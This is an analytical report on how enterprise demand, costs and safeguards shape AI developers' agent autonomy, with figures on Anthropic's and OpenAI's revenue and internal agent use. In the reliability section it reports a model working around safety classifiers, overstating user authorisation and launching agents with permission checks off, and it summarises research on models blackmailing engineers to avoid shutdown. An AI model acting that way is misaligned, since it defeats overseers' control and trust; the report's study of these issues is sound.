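The lower rows may soon matter more. Anthropic tells investors that it does not expect its revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, and that revenue may not grow at all, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). With no growth, the formula gives no finite answer because the company never makes up the loss. OpenAI's run rate was flat in the autumn of 2026, so it then had much more reason than Anthropic to worry about losing a tenth of its sales.

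The calculation assumes steady growth and a single loss that leaves later growth unchanged, but neither assumption is quite true. Anthropic's quarterly growth has ranged from 47% to 144% within a year, and losing a customer also means losing its future spending, which could be large. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. If caution caused no immediate loss but lowered quarterly growth from 47% to 40%, the company would be 6.6 weeks behind after one year and 13 weeks behind after two, and the gap would keep widening.

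Slow growth among cautious customers also reduces their influence. If regulated buyers start with 20% of revenue and increase their spending by 20% a quarter while other customers increase theirs by 47%, the regulated buyers' share falls to 10% within a year. But if banks and hospitals are merely adopting AI later, they may still be increasing their spending when software companies have bought all the AI they can use, and their share would then rise.

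Delayed revenue does not necessarily delay research, either. A tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $1.7 billion, and Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of that quarter. It could cover a quarterly shortfall of that size for years, though slower growth might make investors less generous the next time it needed money. Computing power may be scarcer than cash. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply. When capacity is that short, any that a cautious bank leaves unused can go to another customer or to the developer's own researchers.

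## How spending on coding agents pays for autonomy

For coding, cautious and bold customers pay for much the same thing, an agent that can work for a long time without help. A bank that forbids an agent to move money may still let one rewrite the software that moves it. Enterprise demand therefore does not always push developers towards tighter limits.

### How a coding agent works

An engineer gives a coding agent a task, such as correcting how an app rounds interest payments, and access to the repository, which holds the app's code and change history. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the automated tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Anthropic's prospectus describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as planning, writing, testing and debugging code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

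Companies can give coding agents this autonomy because the agent can work on a separate copy of the code, tests catch many mistakes within minutes, and an engineer can undo most of the mistakes that tests miss. But a mistaken payment or a wrong letter to a patient affects someone outside the organization as soon as the agent sends it. At Goldman Sachs and Stripe, people still review the agents' code, but they can do so after a long run instead of between steps.

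### What a long run costs

AI developers charge for tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that heavy use of Claude Code costs the same per token as the API and that the model rereads files and earlier exchanges at every turn. Each step of a long session therefore tends to use more tokens than the one before.

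The effect is easy to calculate with the list prices of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The model cost $25 per million tokens written, $6.25 per million tokens of new text read and stored, and $0.50 per million tokens of stored text reread. Assume that the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of file contents or test results, so its history grows by 1,500. Over n steps, the model reads a total of

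20,000n + 750n(n − 1) tokens.

| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | 48,500 tokens, $0.30 | 168,500 tokens, $1.05 |
| Stored text reread | 636,500 tokens, $0.32 | 9,256,500 tokens, $4.63 |
| Text written | 10,000 tokens, $0.25 | 50,000 tokens, $1.25 |
| Total | 695,000 tokens, $0.87 | 9,475,000 tokens, $6.93 |

A 100-step task costs eight times as much as a 20-step task. Five separate 20-step tasks would cost $4.36, so the developer takes in about 60% more when the customer runs the same 100 steps as one task. Not all of that is profit, since the developer's computing costs rise too. An agent can summarise its history as it goes, which brings the bill back towards a fixed price per step.

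Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the prospectus passage that Rijo quotes, but the example's costs are still in a realistic range. Its long run averages 73 cents per million tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses paid an effective 68 cents in September, based on data from the corporate spending platform Ramp. The match is partly luck, because Ramp's figure mixes many models.

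Approval points reduce the developer's revenue mainly by leaving the agent idle, since they barely change how many tokens a task needs. An agent that takes 30 seconds per step finishes a 100-step run in 50 minutes, so it can complete 12 runs in a ten-hour night and bring in $83. If it finishes its first run at six in the evening and then waits until morning for an engineer's approval, it brings in only $7.

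### How much revenue coding supplies

Estimates of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue vary widely. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, credits Claude Code with $2.5 billion of annual recurring revenue and 54% of the enterprise coding market. The revenue figure probably dates from early in the year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by late May, and *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to enterprise adoption and Claude Code. At $2.5 billion, Claude Code would have supplied only about 5% of the May total and could hardly have driven growth on that scale.

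In *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, Rojas (2026) gives a later and much larger estimate that enterprises spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, with 70% going to two companies and more than half to one company's coding assistant. If that assistant is Claude Code, as seems very likely, it brought in over $17 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the year will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third, so Claude Code would supply at least a third of it. Anthropic also earns money from other companies' coding tools that run on its models.

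Spending records suggest a higher share. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. That is probably too high for Anthropic's customers as a whole, because Ramp's customers are disproportionately startups and technology firms, and an engineering team's budget may also pay for models inside the company's own products. A reasonable guess is that coding accounts for between a third and two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue.

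Coding seems to matter less to OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI is the second company in the $34 billion market, it took less than a fifth of the spending, or under $7 billion for the year. OpenAI's total revenue was over $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic's prospectus compares spending by individual users of Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, in the third quarter of 2026, as 华尔街见闻 (2026) explains in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. Users who did not use Claude Code averaged under $75 a month, and the top 5% of users who did use it spent roughly 20 times that, or up to about $1,500, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). People often misreport this as Claude Code customers in general spending 20 times as much as others.

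The figure therefore compares the heaviest users in one group with the average user in the other, which exaggerates the typical difference. A fairer comparison uses Rojas's average for a programmer with Claude Code at a large company, which is about $13 a day. That average was $6 some months earlier. Over 21 working days, $13 a day comes to about $273 a month, around four times what the non-coding users spend. At the prices in the worked example, $13 pays for about two 100-step runs a day, while a user who spends $1,500 a month could pay for about ten every working day.

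Kharazian reports, based on Ramp's records, that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, though this presumably covers only revenue from business customers. In October, the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. Kharazian describes the top group as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The finance companies among them are more likely to be young payments or trading firms than old retail banks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that Meta, itself a frontier developer, supplies 3 to 5% of Anthropic's revenue.

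Regulated buyers therefore add to this money through their coding budgets, though they are not its main source. An established bank that gives 5,000 programmers Claude Code at $13 a day would spend about $16 million a year, enough to rank among Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers as of September. It could do this without relaxing any of its rules about customers' accounts.

Spending on customer-facing work has started to catch up, with Kharazian finding that customer service and support teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If that growth continues, more of developers' revenue will come from work in which buyers want firm limits. But Kharazian expects these teams to prefer cheap, fast models to the most capable ones, so their spending may have little influence on how developers build their frontier models.

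### From commercial code to AI research

An agent that learns to find bugs in a payments company's code, read crash logs and restart programs can also do much of the engineering at an AI developer. Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the building blocks the company sells to customers as "the same ones we use to build our own applications".

Better coding agents therefore bring a developer revenue from customers and speed up work on its next model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, Anthropic would want highly autonomous coding agents even if no customer bought them. Customers' spending helps fund these agents and gives the company a commercial reason to build them earlier, though it would probably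 have built them anyway.

Skill at paid programming carries over only partly to machine-learning research, though. RE-Bench, published by the nonprofit METR in November 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning tasks, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are out of date. They still illustrate the difference between trying many small changes quickly, which the agents did well, and using extra time to find a better approach, which the experts did better.

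Even RE-Bench gave the agents a score to improve, whereas a researcher often has to decide what to measure. Paying customers supply developers with plenty of tasks that can be checked quickly, such as speeding up the software that feeds data into a training run, where a test can confirm within minutes that the program is faster and its output is unchanged. They supply fewer tasks like choosing among forty ideas for a better training method with enough computing power to try only three. No quick test can pick the right three. The answer may take weeks, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one.

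How people use Claude Code fits this division. DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It says people made 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80% of the execution. This is weak evidence about the limits of the models' judgement. Customers may have made most of the planning decisions themselves because they knew what they wanted, and the sessions predate the models now on sale.

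Agents with weak research judgement could also speed up AI research a great deal. Suppose engineering takes up 60% of the time in a research project. If agents did all of it almost instantly while people still chose every experiment, only the other 40% of the time would remain, and the project would go 2.5 times as fast. In practice, waiting for computing power would reduce the gain. Engineering is the part of the research that agents can already do, and companies pay for it.

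### The backlash over AI bills

In 2026 many customers began to object to the cost. Ramp reported in *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, and that Uber then used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude with greater value for customers.

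By June the complaint was common enough for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to call it "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that remark and a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% put their cost savings from AI below 10%. A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Such a bill is only possible when agents can run up charges without anyone noticing, so the client's lack of supervision earned revenue for the developer.

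Customers responded partly by choosing cheaper models. Some companies set defaults that steer staff away from the most capable models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. Price cuts also helped, and the effective price per million tokens fell 41% from its March peak. Few companies left the big developers altogether. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used open-source models, and Ramp considers that figure an overestimate.

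The heaviest spenders cut back only briefly. Ramp first estimated that the top 1% of firms spent 9.7% less per employee in August than in July, and SaaStr cites a later version of the data that shows a 13% drop. Holidays may explain some of the drop. By October, the group's spending was above its July level. The recovery fits SemiAnalysis's view that the largest customers supply most of the revenue and were unlikely to cut their spending during the year. But the group is small, and Ramp has revised its estimates for it more than once.

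Cheaper models also cost the developers less revenue than those models' share of tokens suggests. Kharazian reports that the most capable models still received 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%.

The damage to Anthropic was slower growth. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. SaaStr cites an estimate that price cuts cost the company about $600 million in the quarter, which would explain about two-fifths of the $1.4 billion difference. The rest could come from customers who cut their spending, or from the other causes that Mowshowitz suggests.

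### Whether cost restrains agents more than caution

Cost probably limits spending on coding agents more than caution does. Most regulated firms already let agents write code, so their caution does little to reduce the amount of autonomous programming they buy. Cost made even the most enthusiastic companies spend less for a month or two. Caution is the greater limit for payments and loan approvals. Banks keep agents away from these because a mistake would be expensive, and they would do so even if tokens were cheaper.

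Cost has restrained spending more than use, though. Kharazian notes that engineering teams' spending has faltered while their use has kept rising, and that token volume has grown faster than what businesses pay for tokens. Customers who complain about their bills can therefore still delegate more work than before.

Budget caps have a similar weakness, because they limit how much computation a team buys but not what an agent may do with it. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced a feature that gives each team one shared budget. A team could spend that whole budget on one agent that works unattended for several nights. Customers still have good reason to want a limit, because Anthropic resists giving discounts once they have used up the tokens they bought in advance, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting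 for Enterprise Spending*.

A spending cap also covers more work as prices fall. At the prices in the worked example, $300 a month pays for 43 long runs. If the cost per task falls by 40%, as it did from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, $300 pays for 72. Price pressure also gives developers a reason to make their models more efficient, and a model that needs less computation for a customer's task will generally need less for the developer's own research too.

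Trying to save money can lead a company to supervise agents less. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking an agent's work, the review costs $25, more than three times the $6.93 cost of the agent's 100 steps. A finance director who wants to reduce the total can save more by shortening the review than the agent's run.

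## Whether customers' restrictions change what developers train

A developer can satisfy a cautious customer at any of three layers of its product. The innermost layer is the trained model, the billions of numbers (called weights) that training produces. The next layer is the developer's safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests, standing instructions to the model and rules about who may buy access. The outermost layer is the permission settings, which the customer chooses. Only changes to the trained model carry over automatically when the developer uses the model in its own research. The developer's staff would have to copy changes to the other layers deliberately.

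The restrictions that regulated buyers usually ask for, such as approval points and read-only access, don't require training the model. A developer could train a separate, more hesitant copy for one bank, but this wouldn't change the original.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its two most capable products as "the same underlying model". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a model, and found that the only difference was Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, refers to "identical model weights".

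| Layer | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The same weights | The same weights |
| Developer's safeguards | Strong limits on cybersecurity and biology; on general sale | Looser limits in those fields; only for organisations that Anthropic approves |
| Permission settings | The customer's choice | The customer's choice |

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards relied on classifiers, which are separate AI systems. They check each request for signs of hacking, risky biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the others Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic could also adjust the safeguards separately, and it planned to give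 some biologists a version without the biology limits but with the cybersecurity limits.

Mythos 5 spent over a week on largely autonomous genomics research. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine-learning model to compare them. Fable 5's weights also contained the ability to work alone for a week, but a Fable 5 customer who asked for the same project that month would have got Opus 4.8 for most of it, because the classifiers diverted most biology requests.

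This case shows that a developer can sell one model under very different restrictions, even before a bank or software company adds its own permission settings. It doesn't show how Anthropic would build a less autonomous product, because these safeguards restrict the model's help with dangerous subjects rather than how independently it can work.

Even under government pressure, Anthropic changed its safeguards rather than retraining a model. It suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after the United States imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government was concerned about misuse, which a filter suits well,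 and a filter is much quicker to build than a new model. Still, a bank can't take a model off the market, so its complaint is even less likely to lead to retraining.

Anthropic responded to enterprise customers' concerns in a similar way in September, when it released Fable 5.1 with new enterprise safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The article suggests that a release now needs tools that address customers' worries as well as a more intelligent model. The same release cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%, which made long unattended runs cheaper for everyone. Rereading made up two-thirds of the cost of the 100-step coding run worked out earlier, so a cut of that size would halve the cost of such a run.

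Anthropic put countermeasures in place to keep rivals from using Fable 5 for advanced machine learning that could help them train frontier models, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No bank had asked for this restriction. Anthropic has no such reason to keep its own researchers from using the model this way, so for this kind of work the product was more restricted than the model inside the company.

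### How demand could reach the model

Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on business customers' content, which would otherwise be the most obvious way for those customers' habits to enter training. A credit officer's corrections to an agent's drafts, for example, would be excellent material for teaching the next model when a draft needs a human decision. Since the autumn of 2025 the company has trained on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans, where users allow it. The next model may therefore learn from hobbyists who accept every approval prompt without checking, but not from the data of a bank that checks everything.

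A hospital that insists on immediate deletion keeps even more data from the developer. Anthropic refused to allow immediate deletion for its strongest models. From June it required all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater capability to be kept for 30 days, and it promised to use the data only for safety. The data helps Anthropic detect new attacks and reduce false alarms, so business customers' traffic can improve the safeguards without being used to train the model. Buyers who could not accept the retention rule had to do without Fable 5.

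Since developers can't train on a bank's files, they pay people to create similar work. Much of an agent's training takes place in environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model attempts a task and a grader scores the result. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for training.

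This is good evidence that demand from a regulated industry reaches training, but that training makes agents more autonomous. An agent rewarded for finishing spreadsheets learns to finish them. To teach it to stop, someone has to build cases in which the correct response is to leave the task unfinished and ask a manager, and the grader has to give that response full marks. A bank could ask for such cases, but it has little reason to, because its own software can stop the agent at the right point whatever the agent has learned.

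Three customer results for Fable 5, as Anthropic describes them, concern what the model can do, and none measures whether it stops when it should. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had changed a 50-million-line codebase at Stripe in one day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. The trading firm IMC found that the model did very well on almost all of its tests of trading analysis, and it had the highest score on a finance benchmark from Hebbia, which sells AI to financial firms. Some of Fable 5.1's largest gains over Fable 5 were in long agentic tasks and professional knowledge work. Published results don't prove that Anthropic trained for them, but it has an obvious reason to, because it advertises such scores.

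Product metrics can also influence training, sometimes in unintended ways. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the ratings had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Agents have similar metrics, such as how often users interrupt them or abandon a task. If a developer rewarded sessions with few interruptions, it would teach the agent to check with its user less often. A bank's compulsory approvals would count as interruptions unless the developer separated them from real complaints.

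There is clearer evidence that users' complaints loosen the safeguards. In June Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's classifiers were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. By September it had adjusted them to block fewer harmless requests and allowed all Fable 5.1 customers to look for vulnerabilities in source code. That may well have been sensible, since programmers need to find flaws in their own code.

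### Reliability and the length of a run

Banks' requests for reliability are the most likely way for their caution to affect a model's training. A bank wants an agent that follows instructions, respects limits and reports honestly what it has and hasn't done. Controls outside the model can't fully supply these qualities, because a model with broad access can sometimes get round them. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched further agents with their permission checks switched off. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, though a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 cases a day at a million responses a day.

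Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 improved on much of what a bank would ask for. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But a model that is better at obeying a company isn't necessarily more honest with that company's customers. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a company's standing instructions told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

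It is hard to say how much customers contributed to these improvements. Banks want agents that respect constraints, but so do software companies and the Anthropic engineers who use Claude every day. Anthropic would probably have trained for reliability even without regulated customers.

More reliable agents also get longer jobs. Suppose an agent has a chance p of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that a run of n steps contains no violation is (1 − p)^n. If a bank accepts a violation in one run out of a hundred, the longest run it can allow is

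n = ln(0.99) / ln(1 − p).

The limit is 10 steps if p is one in a thousand and 100 steps if p is one in ten thousand. These exact numbers are only illustrative, since real violations tend to cluster, and an agent that misunderstands its task may break the same rule repeatedly. But a bank that asks for an agent ten times as reliable is in effect asking for one it can leave alone for ten times as long, even if it only wanted to make its short runs safer. Other customers and the developer will use the improvement to make their runs longer.

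A model that paused before every irreversible action, even when its settings allowed it to continue, would be less autonomous. Customers rarely have a reason to pay for such a model, because those who want pauses can add them in the settings and the rest would find them annoying. Anthropic also treats too much hesitation as a fault in its tests. Its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 has a category for inappropriate uncooperative behaviour, alongside categories for misuse and for misleading users.

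### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft has proposed to train restraint into its models anyway. In September 2026 it published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for its MAI models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. If Mythos 5.1 had followed that last rule, it would have stopped at the broken permission control.

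No finished model reflects Microsoft's draft code of conduct yet. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft asked the public for feedback on it, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). The company had not trained any model on the draft when it released it, so the draft is so far evidence only of what Microsoft intends.

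The draft is also weak evidence that customers cause such plans, because its stated concern is human control over superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code is "a constitution of sorts" for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft sells to many banks, hospitals and governments, and a model that reliably stops when it is denied access would be easier to sell to them. But a company with these worries could have written the same rules even if no customer had asked for them.

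If Microsoft carries out the plan, its models could end up with more autonomy or less. A model that stops when it is blocked finishes fewer tasks, and its user has to step in more often. But a bank might leave such a model running overnight, since the worst likely result is an unfinished job in the morning. The code covers only the models that Microsoft makes. The company also sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which follow their own developers' rules. A customer who finds that an MAI model gives up too easily can switch to one of those, possibly without leaving Microsoft's cloud.

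### Whether trained restraint would reach the laboratory

Even if customers' restrictions led a developer to train restraint into a model, that restraint might not carry over to the developer's own research cluster. An agent there may be editing experimental code or deciding whether to start a training run, rather than handling payments, patients or loans. A model that has learned to stop before sending money might not recognise starting a training run as the same sort of decision.

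In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well good behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Earlier work had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained older Claude models on different kinds of material and compared how they behaved in these dilemmas and on a separate, automated assessment.

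One training set contained about 85 million tokens of invented temptations similar to those in the test. Training on it improved the models' scores on the test but improved their results on the separate assessment only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on this kind of material, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations unlike its training.

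Another set, of 3 million tokens, showed an assistant giving careful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas. The assistant itself was under no temptation, so this set was much less like the test. Training on it improved the test scores as much as the larger set did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and led to better results on the separate assessment. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers.

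They followed up this idea by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the material concerned the test scenario. The gains also persisted through further training by trial and error, a method developers use to make models better agents. Training in a broad range of safety-related environments also helped.

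These results suggest that how a developer teaches restraint matters more than how much restraint customers such as banks request. Thousands of examples of an agent stopping at a payment limit resemble the invented temptations, and training on them might produce a model that is careful only about payments. Teaching a model why an accountable person should make decisions that are hard to reverse would be more likely to carry over to a training run. But banks usually provide rules for specific actions without a general argument for them, so the developer would have to supply one.

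Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The same bank examples could therefore teach one model that people should stay in charge of important decisions and another only that banks have strict rules.

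Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over much better than others, but their main test used fictional dilemmas, and success on those is weak evidence of good behaviour over weeks of real research. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against people's intentions as low rather than very low, because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that misbehaviour confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

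On this evidence, a model that a developer trained to be restrained for banks would probably be much less restrained in the developer's own laboratory. The restraint might carry over better to tasks common to both settings. A model that has learned not to switch off permission checks while fixing a bank's software could plausibly behave the same way while fixing the software that runs experiments. It is less likely to have learned anything about when an experiment is too risky to run.

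The developer would also have to keep using the restrained model. Monitoring of Anthropic's staff shows that they use Mythos 5.1 in their work, so a trait trained into the product can affect the company's own work. But the system card also mentions a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, which Anthropic uses in some of its tests. A developer that found its model too hesitant for research could keep a similar version for its own staff or train the hesitation out, and its customers might not find out.

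## How much more developers use agents than their customers do

Staff at frontier AI developers hand far more work to agents than most of their customers do. The published figures leave little doubt of this, but they measure very different things, and some of the most striking comparisons mix two measures.

### OpenAI's staff and OpenAI's customers

OpenAI has published the most direct comparison. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how three groups used the company's Codex agent up to 11 June 2026: OpenAI's own workers, customers on business and enterprise plans, and individuals on free or paid personal plans.

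| | OpenAI workers | Organisational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex at least once in 28 days | nearly all | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of all tokens written by Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in the week studied | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Growth in daily running time for very heavy users (99th percentile), spring 2026 | 88% | about 25% | about 50% |

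The top row counts people and the next row counts text, so comparing OpenAI's 99.8% of text with the organisations' 17.3% of people exaggerates the gap. Codex already produced most of the organisations' text too.

The text measure is also distorted, because one person who leaves an agent running can generate more text than dozens who ask a chatbot short questions. Among engineers at customer organisations, Codex wrote 88.3% of all tokens, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8% because many didn't use it at all. OpenAI's own figure falls much less when averaged this way. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) puts Codex's share at more than 85% for the average worker at the company.

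Codex is also an imperfect stand-in for agentic work. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex and 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT involved an outside tool such as a web browser or a program. If a bank built its own agent on OpenAI's API, that wouldn't count as use of either product, so the study may understate how much organisations rely on agents. The study also groups banks with software startups, and regulated buyers could use agents much less than the average.

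At some point in the week studied, 28.6% of the OpenAI workers who used Codex had five or more agents running at once, while most customers ran one at a time. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents did about 71 hours of work on an average day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. Anthropic's customers mostly used agents in short bursts in January 2026. The news site The Decoder reports that the median step in Claude Code that month lasted about 45 seconds, and that only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

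Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's own use in the second half of 2025 looked much like organisations' use in June 2026, which puts customers roughly six months to a year behind. They could catch up quickly. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters barely used Codex in January 2026, but it wrote about 20% of their tokens by early April and about 75% within another month. However, OpenAI was running training sessions and pressing every department to adopt Codex at the time, which a bank's compliance department is unlikely to do.

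### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has published more about how much of its research is done by agents. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. By November the share was over 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The report also cites Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026.

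Thirty thousand agents running nonstop would work about 5 million hours a week, as much as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. That fits Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour only if the company had about 21,000 employees, which is almost certainly too many. The count of 30,000 probably includes agents started by other agents. It may also include idle agents, since Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

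A more informative figure comes from a six-level scale of automation. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work, and at AL5 it works fully autonomously. AL1 and AL2 cover lighter forms of help. At AL3, labelled "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At AL4, labelled "AI leads", a person gives a high-level request and the agent completes most of the task from end to end, but people still supervise, correct its course and approve the result.

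Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where agents do much of the labour under close direction.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but the scale may exaggerate it. If a lot of work sat just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have pushed much of it over. More importantly, a company-wide average can hide uneven use of agents. Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents could be leading every task in one line of research while people stay closely involved in most others.

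Google has published less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generated 50% of new code at Google early in 2026. That figure covers the whole company, where most programmers don't train AI models, so it is weak evidence of what Google DeepMind's researchers do. It also may not be comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because "AI-generated" could include the short completions that an editor suggests while a person types.

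### Agent workdays and daily bills

OpenAI compares the time its agents run with the time its researchers work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. Before June, the ratio was below 1. Pistillo and colleagues report that it had reached 5.7 by November, an increase of 84% in about three months.

An agent workday is eight hours of running time, including time from parallel agents and agents started by other agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. At a ratio of 5.7, a researcher's eight-hour day is matched by almost 46 hours of agent time. This doesn't mean the agents do the work of 5.7 researchers, because an hour spent on a failed approach counts as much as an hour spent finding the answer.

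The cost of this work rose even faster. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows that the median researcher used almost no agent computation in February, about $150 worth a day in June and about $600 worth a day in late August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day by November.

The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of computation a day in August, about 46 times the $13 average for programmers with Claude Code at large companies. At $600 a day, a researcher uses $12,600 in a month of 21 working days. The heaviest customers come close to that: among the 1% of businesses that spend most on AI in Ramp's records, the median firm spent $10,200 per employee in October. The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI may not value its own computation at the prices customers pay.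 Still, the largest gap may be between a small group of very heavy users, which includes the developers, and almost everyone else, probably including most regulated buyers.

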